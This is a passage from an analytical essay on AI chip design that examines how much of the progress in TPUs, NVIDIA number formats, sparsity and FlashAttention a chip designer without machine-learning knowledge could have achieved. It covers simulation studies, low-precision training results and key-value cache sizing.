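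A designer who cannot forecast can therefore hedge, and Google's record suggests that this works well. The block diagram of TPU v2, from 2017, still fits every training TPU up to Ironwood, released in 2025. In their 2026 retrospective, Jouppi and colleagues credit this to six early decisions. Five are hardware ideas that a restricted designer would know: systolic arrays, high-bandwidth memory, fast links between chips, software-managed memory, and vector units. Jouppi compares adding matrix operations to a vector processor with what the Cray-1 supercomputer did for vectors in 1975, and the network of links with that of the Cray T3D from about 1993. The sixth decision, to use short floating-point numbers that favour range over precision, such as bfloat16, required measurements on neural networks.

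The TPU design may have lasted partly because researchers kept choosing models that suited such chips, as Hooker's hardware lottery would predict. Transformers, for example, process a whole text in parallel, which suits a large matrix unit much better than the step-by-step processing of recurrent networks.

Designers who know their chip is for AI can also make poor design choices. Graphcore, a company that made AI chips, gave its IPU 900 megabytes of on-chip memory and no attached main memory. TPU v4's peak arithmetic speed was only 10 percent higher than the IPU's, but it was 4.3 to 4.5 times as fast on two standard training tests with systems of equal size, according to the 2023 paper.

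### A unit for embeddings

The most specialised part of the training TPUs is the SparseCore, which Google included from TPU v2 onwards but did not disclose until 2023. It is designed for recommendation models, which choose advertisements, videos and search results. These models turn inputs such as words into numbers by looking each one up in a table called an embedding. A table might hold 100 numbers for each of 80,000 words. One model's tables can fill several terabytes, so Google spreads them over many chips. The lookups involve little arithmetic but many small reads from scattered addresses and irregular messages between chips, and a large matrix unit helps with neither.

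The SparseCore has 16 small processors, each with its own channel to memory. They fetch table rows, combine them, and write back changes during training. The SparseCores use about 5 percent of TPU v4's area and power. When Jouppi and colleagues moved the tables to the memory of ordinary CPUs, one of Google's recommendation models ran 5 to 7 times slower. Because this test moved the work elsewhere, it probably overstates the SparseCore's advantage over a simpler lookup circuit on the same chip.

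A restricted designer could probably have invented the SparseCore from a recording of memory addresses, which would show the huge tables, the scattered reads and the rows that many examples use at once. The designer would have found it harder to judge whether recommendation models would stay important enough to justify one. Those models' share of the workload did fall, but engineers now also use the SparseCore to handle some of the communication between chips for transformers while the matrix units keep calculating.

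Google also gained speed by changing a model to suit the chip. In one recommendation model, the SparseCores were idle about 25 percent of the time because the matrix units were overloaded. An automated search rebalanced the model's layers while maintaining its quality, and the model ran over 10 percent faster. Improvements of that size had previously taken more than ten experts about half a year. The search replaced much of the experts' understanding with an accuracy test, but it also required permission to change the model, which chipmakers often lack.

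### What simulation revealed about TPU 8i

Google's architects now explore such trade-offs with the help of AI agents. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that TPU architects use every day. The architects simulate proposed chips on a range of models, and Coco stores the results in a database. When someone asks why one design beats another, the agents compare the two at the same response time and look for the operations that account for the difference. They must fetch every number from the database, because no language model has been trained on simulations of chips that don't exist yet.

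In one case study, Coco compared Ironwood, which has 128 megabytes of software-managed on-chip memory, with TPU 8i, which has 384. The extra memory helped mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 64 experts, and only when the chip had to respond in under two seconds. The benefit faded with more experts or a looser time limit.

The reason is where the experts' weights are when the chip needs them. Suppose each expert's weights take up 50 megabytes. The older chip's own memory could hold at most two experts, so it would have to keep fetching others from main memory, and the arithmetic units would often wait. The newer chip could hold seven. For models of the right shape, Kushnir and colleagues found a batch size at which the experts' weights just fit, so the chip could keep some in place and load others before it needed them. With many more experts, the weights presumably no longer fit. With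 a looser time limit, the chip can process larger batches, so each fetch probably serves enough tokens that fetching no longer holds up the arithmetic.

Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a different reason for the larger memory, saying that engineers sized it to hold the key-value cache of reasoning models. The memory can serve both purposes. But the simulated benefit is considerably narrower than a tripling of memory might suggest, and nobody could have worked it out from the specifications alone.

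A designer needs the sizes of the matrices, how often inputs use each one, and the time limit to find the threshold of 64 experts. A workload description could include all of this and call the experts "groups of constants" without changing the answer. Kushnir and colleagues did not test Coco with a language model that lacked knowledge of machine learning, so it is unclear how much their agents relied on that knowledge to choose simulations and explain the results.

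### From torus to Boardfly

The second case study concerned the network between chips. Ironwood uses a torus, a grid in which each chip connects to its nearest neighbours and the chips on each edge connect to those on the opposite edge. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the most distant chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. A torus works well for ordinary training, where the chips mainly add up their results by passing them from neighbour to neighbour.

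When a mixture-of-experts model has its experts on different chips, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Every extra hop uses capacity that other messages need, so Google gave TPU 8i a network with shorter routes, called Boardfly. The four chips on a board all connect to one another, eight boards form a fully connected group, and up to 36 groups connect in the same way, for up to 1,152 chips. A message takes at most three hops to reach the right exit from its group, one to cross to another group, and three more to reach its destination.

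Coco simulated both networks with the same batch size and the same division of the model among chips. The chips were limited by waiting for the network when connected in a torus, but switching to Boardfly made arithmetic the bottleneck. Kushnir and colleagues do not report how much faster the models ran. Some of the real chip's improvement will also come from faster links, which have double the total bandwidth of the previous generation's, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

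A restricted designer could have reached the same conclusion from a record of which chips send data to which. Recommendation models had produced this traffic pattern years earlier, because their embedding lookups also send data between all pairs of chips. For TPU v4, Google rewired some links of the torus to better handle this traffic and achieved up to 1.63 times the throughput. A designer who saw only the recommendation workload would have had a reason to try new networks, but perhaps not to give up the torus on a whole line of chips.

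### Who could supply the forecast

Simulation can show how a chip would run a given model, but someone has to predict which models people will be running when the chip is ready. The Next Platform (2023) reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave a timetable of 6 to 12 months to explore designs, a year to implement one, 6 months to prepare it for the factory, and 12 months to manufacture, test and scale up. Kushnir and colleagues note that each generation of accelerators requires committing billions of dollars years before anyone can use it. They also say that when Google updates its hardware specifications and model assumptions each quarter, a new chip's expected advantage over its predecessor can shift by tens of percent.

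TPU 8i's designers had to forecast how popular mixture-of-experts models would be, roughly how many experts they would have, and how long users would wait. The simulations suggest that the larger memory would help much less if most models in 2026 had hundreds of experts. The designers could not have determined this from workloads recorded three years earlier.

The designer doesn't have to make the forecast, though. In the same 2023 talk, Dean told computer architects that models would increasingly use only some of their parts for each input, that chips would therefore have to exchange data quickly in all directions, and that memory capacity would be strained. On Dean's timetable, the design of TPU 8i would have started at about that time. The advice takes up a few lines, and a restricted designer could have acted on it without knowing why models were changing. Google's architects already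 work this way to some extent, with model details stored alongside chip specifications in Coco's database.

Forecasts from machine learning experts can be wrong, as the TPU team learned when the large batches they expected did not appear. A restricted designer would face the same risk, with the added disadvantage that the forecast depends partly on the hardware. Developers might keep a model below 64 experts if they knew the model would then run better on the chip, so chip designers and model developers need to negotiate. Jouppi and colleagues count designing chips and software within one organisation among the TPU's main strengths.

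A restricted designer could take part in that bargaining by reporting what each option would require and letting developers choose. It would miss any trade-off that neither side thought to ask about. It would also learn from every exchange, which is Drexler's problem again. After a few years of quarterly updates, it would know a good deal about how neural networks were changing, no matter what its makers had left out of its training.

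## Low-precision arithmetic in Nvidia's chips

NVIDIA's fastest chips now do thousands of times as many operations per second as the Kepler chips of 2012. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, has estimated how much each kind of change contributed to this gain. His estimates make it possible to consider which parts of the gain a designer who knew nothing about neural networks could have achieved.

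### A thousandfold gain and its parts

In a 2023 talk, Dally compared the peak inference speeds of seven chips. Kepler could do 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100, the newest, could do 4,000 trillion, roughly a thousandfold gain in ten years. Dally attributed the gain to four factors that multiply to 1,000: 16x from number formats, 12.5x from complex instructions, 2.5x from the manufacturing process and 2x from sparsity, which means skipping weights that are zero.

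Because the factors multiply, calculating their shares requires logarithms. Number formats, for example, account for log 16 / log 1,000 = 1.204 / 3, or 40 percent.

Dally updated the estimate in a talk at the National University of Singapore on 20 May 2026. According to a transcript, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), the gain had reached about 5,000x over 12 years, ending with NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Dally gave a factor for each source of the gain except instructions. Dividing 5,000 by those factors leaves about 13x for instructions.

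| Source of the gain | Ten years (2023 talk) | Share | Twelve years (2026 talk) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 40% | 32x | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 37% | about 13x | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 13% | 3x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 10% | 2x | 8% |
| Two dies sold as one GPU | | | 2x | 8% |
| Total | 1,000x | | 5,000x | |

Dally's split of the thousandfold gain is rough. It omits power, which rose from 300 watts to 700 between Kepler and the H100 and should account for some of the gain. Dally also credits each halving of the number of bits with a fourfold gain, but on the chips themselves it has usually doubled the peak rate. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) lists the A100 of 2020 at 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 624 with 8-bit and 1,248 with 4-bit. At 2x per halving, number formats would explain 4x of the thousandfold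 gain, or 20 percent on a logarithmic scale.

Peak figures also leave out memory bandwidth, which rose only 13.6x, from 250 gigabytes per second in Kepler to 3,400 in the H100. By the roofline bound, decode for a single user speeds up in proportion to bandwidth, and by another 4x if the weights take 8 bits instead of 32. The combined speedup is about 54x, far below 1,000x, though number formats still account for about a third of it on a logarithmic scale. Even when memory is not the limit, chips rarely reach their peak. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives typical utilization during training as 20 to 70 percent of peak.

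The manufacturing gain required no knowledge of the workload, and it was small. Dally put the gain in performance per watt from NVIDIA's move from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one at 3x, less than the sevenfold improvement the process names might suggest. This weakens the view that general improvements would have given AI most of what it needed. The view holds up better for memory bandwidth, which is also a general-purpose improvement and grew about five times as much.

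### Instructions that multiply matrices

Kepler used most of its energy to fetch and decode instructions and collect their inputs. By Dally's figures, this overhead was about 30 picojoules per instruction, regardless of how much arithmetic the instruction did. Nvidia's engineers therefore made each instruction do more. In 2017 they added one that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix. Each of the 16 outputs takes four multiplications and four additions, so a single instruction performs 64 of each.

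| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Energy for arithmetic | Share of energy lost to overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 95% |
| Dot product | 4 | 6 pJ | 83% |
| Matrix multiplication | 64 | 110 pJ | 21% |

Including overhead, a multiply-add uses 31.5 picojoules on its own and 2.2 as part of a matrix instruction, a 14-fold reduction that is close to Dally's figure of 12.5. In the GPUs NVIDIA was shipping in 2026, overhead was down to about 11 percent.

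To see the need for this instruction, a designer has to know that the chip will spend most of its time multiplying matrices, which a workload description would make obvious. In the Singapore talk, Dally called matrix instructions "fairly fundamental" because nearly every application needs them. He warned against narrower choices, such as supporting only one matrix size or building a particular form of attention into the hardware. Matrix instructions also benefit scientific users. According to *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the H100 does 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second with its matrix units and 34 trillion without them.

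The saving also depends on the number format. At 32 bits, the arithmetic in a multiply-add takes 4.6 picojoules, so overhead is a smaller share of the total energy to begin with. By the same figures, a matrix instruction would cut the energy per multiply-add from 34.6 picojoules to about 5.1, a saving of less than 7x. A designer who saw the need for matrix instructions but had no reason to shorten the numbers would have got only about half the benefit.

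### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, and its value is ± mantissa × 2^exponent. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) explains that the range of values a format covers depends on the number of exponent bits, and the precision within that range depends on the number of mantissa bits.

To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. As in long multiplication, every bit of one mantissa is multiplied by every bit of the other, so two 4-bit mantissas need 16 one-bit products and two 8-bit mantissas need 64. The circuitry and energy a multiplier needs therefore grow roughly with the square of its width. In the measurements Dally uses, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one takes 3.1, about 16 times as much. The energy needed to add or move numbers falls only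 in proportion to the number of bits.

The table below shows what happens to 0.1 and 0.00000001 in five formats. Each multiplier size is the square of the mantissa width, counting a leading 1 that the formats don't store. WikiChip gives the sizes for the 32-bit and 16-bit formats, and the same rule gives the other two.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Relative multiplier size | 0.1 becomes | 0.00000001 becomes |
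|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 576 | 0.1000000 | 0.00000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 121 | 0.09998 | 0 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 64 | 0.1001 | 0.00000001001 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 16 | 0.1016 | 0 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

FP16 and bfloat16 take the same space in memory, but FP16 is more precise and bfloat16 covers a much wider range. Training involves many tiny corrections, which FP16 can round to zero unless the programmer scales them up first. Wang and Kanwar (2019) explain in *BFloat16* that Google chose bfloat16 for its TPUs because its engineers had learned from years of training networks that networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the mantissa. The choice also halved the size of the multiplier.

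### Four-bit numbers that share a scale

The 4-bit format E2M1 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, which are too few values to be useful without a scale factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes in detail how each small block of numbers can share one. In the industry format MXFP4, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 numbers share a scale stored in FP8, and the whole matrix has a further 32-bit scale.

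For example, NVFP4 would store the block 9, 3, −1.6 and 0.2 (real blocks are longer) with a scale of 1.5, because that turns the largest number into 6. Dividing by 1.5 gives 6, 2, −1.07 and 0.13, which round to 6, 2, −1 and 0. Multiplying back gives 9, 3, −1.5 and 0. MXFP4 would have to use a scale of 2, and the same steps would give 8, 3, −2 and 0.

Outliers are the main danger. If the 9 were a 90, the scale would be 15 and the other three numbers would round to zero. Smaller blocks limit this damage but need more scale factors, which take up space. An NVFP4 number occupies 4.5 bits rather than 4, because every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale. Another remedy is to clip the outliers, so that the few available values cover the range where most of the numbers lie. Dally reports that clipping at the best point makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

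A restricted designer could work out much of this with ordinary signal processing. Given a recording of the numbers as well as the operations, the designer could plot the numbers' distribution and find the block size and clipping point that minimise the average squared error. But the designer would still not know whether the smallest error achievable with 4 bits was acceptable.

### Skipping half the weights

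Sparsity also changes the result of a computation, because it removes some of the weights. Dally and Song Han found in 2015 that they could delete most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. Dally then spent four or five years looking for hardware that could take advantage of this, which was difficult because zeros in random places disrupt the regular flow of data through a chip. Two experimental accelerators, EIE and SCNN, produced only marginal gains when Dally counted the whole system.

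The solution was to force the zeros into a pattern, known as 2:4 sparsity, with at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. Suppose the four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7, and the inputs are 2, 5, 4 and 1. Software deletes the two weights nearest zero and stores the other two along with their positions, first and fourth. The chip uses the positions to select the matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four. The result is 0.9 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1, whereas all four weights would have given 0.8. Developers then retrain the network so that the remaining weights make up for the missing ones.

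A designer working from a workload description would have little reason to think of 2:4 sparsity, because the weights in an ordinary network are not zero until someone deletes them. The designer would have to know, or be told, that the network can recover from the deletion. Of the four factors, this one depends most on understanding neural networks, and it may also have delivered the least. SemiAnalysis complains that NVIDIA quotes its headline speeds with 2:4 sparsity, "which no one uses". Including it raises the H100's figure from 989 trillion to 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. "No one" may be an exaggeration, but if most customers don't use the feature, the practical gain over the decade was closer to 500x.

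### What a list of operations leaves out

Number formats and sparsity together account for a factor of 32 in Dally's thousandfold gain, and instructions and manufacturing account for the remaining factor of 31. A restricted designer could have achieved the factor of 31 from a workload description, or perhaps only 17 if the numbers had stayed at 32 bits. The gain from number formats and sparsity depends on how much error a neural network tolerates.

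A workload description doesn't specify how much numerical precision the workload needs. A matrix product in a fluid simulation and one in a language model can have the same dimensions, order of memory accesses and arithmetic intensity, so their descriptions would be identical. The simulation may need 64-bit numbers while the language model works with 4-bit ones, but even a skilled designer couldn't tell this from the descriptions. An executable reference makes the problem worse because the chip's outputs must match it exactly. A 4-bit chip would fail the comparison on almost every number, even if the language model's answers hardly changed.

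This argument seems to me to be correct as far as it goes, but it has two limits.

A description of a program normally includes its number format, so a designer who receives a recording of a current language model can copy the format that AI developers have already tested. The designer still can't tell whether the next chip could use a lower-precision format. The argument also assumes that nobody gives the designer an accuracy test.

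With such a test, a designer who knows nothing about machine learning could find the answer by trial. An 8-bit floating-point format has one sign bit and seven bits to divide between exponent and mantissa, which leaves eight possibilities. The designer could simulate each with several block sizes, run a trained network on test questions, and choose the format that passes with the least hardware. This is quick for inference because it requires no training. The same procedure would have justified the 8-bit integers in Google's first TPU, and it works for compressing the key-value cache. The reply therefore holds for inference, provided that the test covers networks like those the chip will run.

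### Testing formats for training

Training is harder to test, because rounding errors affect every later step and a single trial can take weeks. The best evidence that cheap trials are enough comes from *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and three universities. (Quantisation means converting numbers to a coarser format.) They ran 366 training runs, nearly all on models of 41 to 679 million weights, and simulated the formats in software because no chip supports them all. They then fitted a formula for the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The part of the loss due to low precision is

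penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log₂B / (γ (E + 0.5)^δ (M + 0.5)^ν),

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, E and M the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and B the number of values that share a scale. The Greek letters are constants fitted to the results. For a given number of bits, the formula shows how best to divide them. The answers are E2M1 for 4 bits, E4M3 for 8 and bfloat16 for 16, all of which chip companies already use. The formula also predicted the losses of models with up to 70 billion weights.

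A restricted designer could have run this procedure and arrived at the industry's formats without any theory of learning. But the experiments made the problem easier than it is in practice. Training a layer takes three matrix products, one forward and two backward, with six inputs in total. The researchers rounded only the three inputs that did the least harm when rounded, and kept the gradients (which indicate how to change each weight) in high precision. A chip that trains entirely in 4-bit arithmetic has to round the gradients too.

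NVIDIA has shown that training in 4-bit precision can work. In its 2025 report, it trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in the 4-bit format NVFP4, and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while the FP8 model scored 62.62 percent, though the 4-bit model did somewhat worse at coding. NVIDIA has since used the approach for a larger model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for each token, and trained on 20 trillion tokens. To measure how much low precision affected the loss, the developers switched copies of the model to bfloat16 at three points and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. The copies' loss differed from the original model's by less than 0.4 percent on average.

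When NVIDIA used 4-bit numbers in every linear layer of the 12-billion-weight model, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. A designer who tried only that would have concluded that 4-bit training was impossible. NVIDIA's engineers kept about 15 percent of the layers, mostly the last ones, in higher precision. They also rounded gradients at random, so that 2.3 becomes 3 in 30 percent of cases and 2 in the rest, which makes the average correct. Before one of the matrix multiplications in the backward pass, they applied a Hadamard transform, which spreads an outlier over all the numbers in its block. For two numbers, it replaces a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so 90 and 3 become about 66 and 62. Applying it to both inputs leaves the product unchanged.

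Random rounding and Hadamard transforms are techniques from numerical computing, so a restricted designer might well try them. Testing one layer at a time would show which layers need more precision. So even here, accuracy tests could replace a good deal of understanding, if the designer could run enough trials for long enough.

The length of the test runs is the bigger difficulty. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of 4-bit training on models with 8 and 30 billion weights. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. With 4-bit numbers in all its layers, the 8-billion-weight model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged, although a close variant of the method had worked on small models in shorter runs. Agrusa and colleagues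 conclude that short trials can detect catastrophic instability but cannot show whether a method will stay accurate at scale.

The developers of the open language model *Apertus* (2025) had a similar experience when they switched to an 8-bit format, FP8, late in training. The switch raised speed by 26 percent and barely changed the loss at first. After about 300 billion tokens of stable training, the loss rose substantially, and they went back to the earlier format. In later work they made FP8 training more stable by moving the normalisation layers, which keep values within a moderate range. This changed the network itself, so a designer who had to treat the network as fixed could not have done it.

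Long trials are expensive, but a company that spends billions of dollars on a generation of chips can afford many that train 8 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. For every token, the three products in training each take one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about six operations per weight in total. Such a trial therefore takes about 1.4 × 10²² operations, which one hundred Rubin GPUs running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak could do in about a day. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 460 times as many operations.

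It is less clear which trials to run. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) found that, of the remedies it tested, only a fixed Hadamard transform stabilised training. Adding randomness did not help, whereas NVIDIA's method relies on random rounding. The two studies used different formats and models, and the MXFP4 study warns that methods that work in one setting may fail in another. The kind of training also matters. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from scores. Training stayed stable when the model wrote its answers in FP8 but learned in bfloat16. When it also learned in FP8, it typically began to produce garbled text after about 100 steps. A designer who tested accuracy only in ordinary training would have missed this failure.

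Specialists also discover most of these facts by experiment, but they know which experiments are worth running and what to change when one fails. A restricted designer could make up for some of this with more trials, but that would mean running hundreds of training experiments and studying the failures, which is machine learning research. To prevent that, its makers would need people to run the experiments and report only the scores, and the designer would depend on those people to test every new idea.

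Chip designers can also support several formats without first working out what each is good for. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, introduced in 2024, can multiply matrices in MXFP8, MXFP6, MXFP4 and NVFP4. NVIDIA released them before it published its long 4-bit training run, and its customers worked out afterwards what each format was good for. A restricted designer could also support several formats, but would need some reason to give so much of the chip to formats that look useless for ordinary computing.

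### The 64-bit arithmetic that science needs

The 64-bit units that NVIDIA added for its scientific users take up space that could hold much more low-precision arithmetic for AI. A 64-bit number has a 53-bit mantissa, counting the leading 1, so by the square rule its multiplier is about 700 times the size of a 4-bit number's.

Nvidia has increasingly favoured AI in its chip designs. Rubin performs 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second, one trillion fewer than the four-year-old H100 (TechBriefly, 2026). Its top speed for AI training is about 17 times the H100's, comparing 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin with 8-bit on the H100. AMD's MI300X can perform 81.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second without using its matrix units, more than twice as many as Rubin.

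NVIDIA still sells Rubin for scientific work such as climate modelling and fluid dynamics, and lists Los Alamos National Laboratory among the customers (NVIDIA, 2026). To make up for the missing 64-bit units, NVIDIA's software can compute a high-precision product from several low-precision ones. This is like splitting 1,234 × 5,678 into four products of two-digit numbers, 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78, then shifting and adding the results. TechBriefly puts Rubin's speed with this technique at up to 200 trillion 64-bit operations per second, for matrix products only, and notes that AMD doubts how well it works in real applications. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* cites speedups of up to 13.2x on recent chips, but the project is investigating hidden drawbacks that depend on the range of the numbers involved.

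Emulation by simple splitting gives a restricted designer no reason to fill a chip with short multipliers for scientific users alone. Cutting each number into k pieces makes each multiplier k² times smaller, but it also takes k² products to replace one, so the designer saves no chip area on multipliers. Cleverer schemes need fewer products, which makes short multipliers somewhat more attractive. But emulation is attractive mainly because AI customers have already paid for an enormous number of short multipliers, and a designer who had only scientific users in mind would probably have kept the 64-bit units.

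## Attention and memory bandwidth in inference chips

A new number format changes a network's outputs, so choosing one requires an accuracy test. Some of the most valuable improvements to language-model inference only reorganise the work without changing the outputs, and a designer could find them from a workload description alone. Others change the model itself, so someone has to show that it still works. Improvements to attention, the operation through which a language model draws on earlier text, include both kinds.

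### The attention formula and the key-value cache

*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) gives the calculation for one attention head as

S = QKᵀ/√d, P = softmax(S), O = PV.

The matrices Q, K and V contain the tokens' queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d is the length of each key. S contains a score for each query-key pair. Softmax replaces each score sᵢ in a row with exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Each row of O is then a weighted average of the values.

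During prefill, Q has a row for every token in the prompt, so the chip can use each key and value many times per fetch. During decode, Q has only one row, so the chip uses each key and value only once per fetch. Arithmetic intensity is then about 1, as it is for the weights, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) traces the problem to the way transformers generate text. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip normally has to produce them one at a time.

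The size of the key-value cache follows from the model's dimensions:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads, and its keys and values are 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the same figure. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 66 gigabytes. On NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which reads memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, reading that much adds 3.4 milliseconds to the time it takes to generate each token.

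### How FlashAttention works

Prefill has a different memory problem. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, S has 10 billion entries per head, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. A straightforward program writes S to main memory, reads it back to compute softmax, writes P, and reads P back to multiply it by V. In 2022 Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, which works through S in blocks small enough for on-chip memory and never stores the whole matrix. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention ran two to three times as fast as the standard attention code in the machine learning library PyTorch.

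Softmax is difficult to compute block by block because each weight depends on a sum over the whole row, which the chip can't complete until it reaches the last block. Programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score before taking exponentials, since exp(89) is too big for a 32-bit floating-point number, and the largest score might be in the last block too.

FlashAttention gets around both problems by storing three things for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ), and a running total of the values, each multiplied by its exponential (o). Following the algorithm in *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026), the chip takes these steps for each new block of keys and values:

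1. Compute the block's scores, and let m′ be the larger of m and the block's highest score.
2. Multiply ℓ and o by exp(m − m′), which converts the old totals to the new maximum.
3. For each score s in the block, add exp(s − m′) to ℓ, and add exp(s − m′) times the matching value to o.
4. Replace m with m′.

After the last block, it divides o by ℓ.

Suppose that a query's scores for four tokens are 1, 3, 4 and 2, that the tokens' values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and that each block holds two tokens. The table uses powers of 2 instead of powers of e to keep the numbers simple.

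| | Largest score | Running sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 3 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.25×10 + 1×20 = 22.5 |
| After block 2 | 4 | 0.5×1.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.875 | 0.5×22.5 + 1×30 + 0.25×40 = 51.25 |

The answer is 51.25 / 1.875 = 27.33. Computing softmax over all four scores at once also gives (2×10 + 8×20 + 16×30 + 4×40) / (2 + 8 + 16 + 4) = 820 / 30 = 27.33.

The method works because exp(s − m) × exp(m − m′) = exp(s − m′), and because the factor exp(−m) appears in both o and ℓ and cancels when the chip divides o by ℓ. This holds for any numbers, including those unrelated to language. An engineer who knew only the list of operations would see the chip write an enormous matrix and immediately read it back, which is a good reason to look for a way to avoid storing it. The right block size depends on the amount of on-chip memory. The recording would also show that the scores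 between a token and later tokens are always set to minus infinity, because a language model may not use information from later tokens. Their exponentials are zero, so the chip can skip nearly half of the matrix without changing the answer.

The history of FlashAttention gives some reason for caution, though. *Online Normalizer Calculation for Softmax* showed how to compute softmax with a running maximum and sum in 2018, a year after the first transformer, but machine learning researchers didn't build FlashAttention on this method until 2022. The algebra didn't require their expertise, so they may simply have cared more about the problem than chip engineers did.

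FlashAttention also saves less memory traffic in decode. With a single query, each head computes only one score per cached token, but the chip still has to read that token's key and value, which together contain 256 numbers in a model like Llama.

### Exponentials as a bottleneck

After FlashAttention removed most of the memory traffic in prefill, the softmax exponentials began to limit prefill speed. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) reports that each processing block of NVIDIA's B200 GPU can do 8,192 16-bit matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. With a head dimension of 128, each score takes 256 operations to compute and another 256 to apply to its value vector. The matrix units can therefore handle 8,192 / 512 = 16 scores per cycle. Each score needs one exponential, so the exponential unit can only just keep up. With 4-bit matrix products, which are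 several times faster, it is much too slow.

NVIDIA's later B300 does 32 exponentials per cycle, according to *FLAMIA* (2026). A restricted designer could have asked for this change after counting one exponential per 512 matrix operations in a workload description.

Programmers had meanwhile found a way to compute some of the exponentials on the chip's ordinary multiply-add units. FlashAttention-4, by Zadouri and colleagues, splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction, so that 2^−3.7 becomes 2^−4 × 2^0.3. The whole number only sets the exponent bits of the result, and the multiply-add units can approximate 2^0.3 with a polynomial, with a relative error of at most 0.0088 percent. Zadouri and colleagues could check each result against an accurate exponential without running a language model.

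*Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* uses a coarser approximation that restricts each exponential to a power of two or 1.5 times a power of two, so 1.2, for example, becomes 1. Comparing individual numbers can't show whether an error of that size matters, so the researchers had to measure how closely whole language models matched their original behaviour. A designer with only a workload description could safely use the polynomial but would have no grounds for using the coarser method.

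### Sharing keys and values

Sharing key-value heads helps decode much more than either of these methods. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so 16 query heads share each set of keys and values. If every query head had its own, the cache for 128,000 tokens would take about 1,060 gigabytes instead of 66. Sharing also raises the arithmetic intensity of attention in decode from about 1 to 16, because the chip can use each number it reads for 16 queries.

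A model with separate heads cannot be converted algebraically into an equivalent model with shared heads. Suppose a token's value is 10 in one head and 20 in another. If the two heads have to share a single value, such as 15, both outputs change, but the later layers were trained on the old outputs. Developers therefore have to train the model with shared heads from the start or retrain it afterwards. A chip designer who had to match the outputs of an executable reference could not use shared heads or a 4-bit format, because both change the outputs.

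Zhao and colleagues describe other ways to shrink the cache. One is to store it in fewer bits, which usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Another is to keep only a window of the most recent tokens, which weakens reasoning over long texts. An accuracy test could easily miss that weakness, because discarding older tokens changes nothing if all the test texts fit in the window.

DeepSeek went further with multi-head latent attention. The model uses a learned matrix to compress the keys and values of all its heads into one short vector per token in each layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and caches 576 numbers per token in each, which takes 70,272 bytes per token. The cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes 9 gigabytes, about a seventh as much as in Llama 3.1 405B, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more weights.

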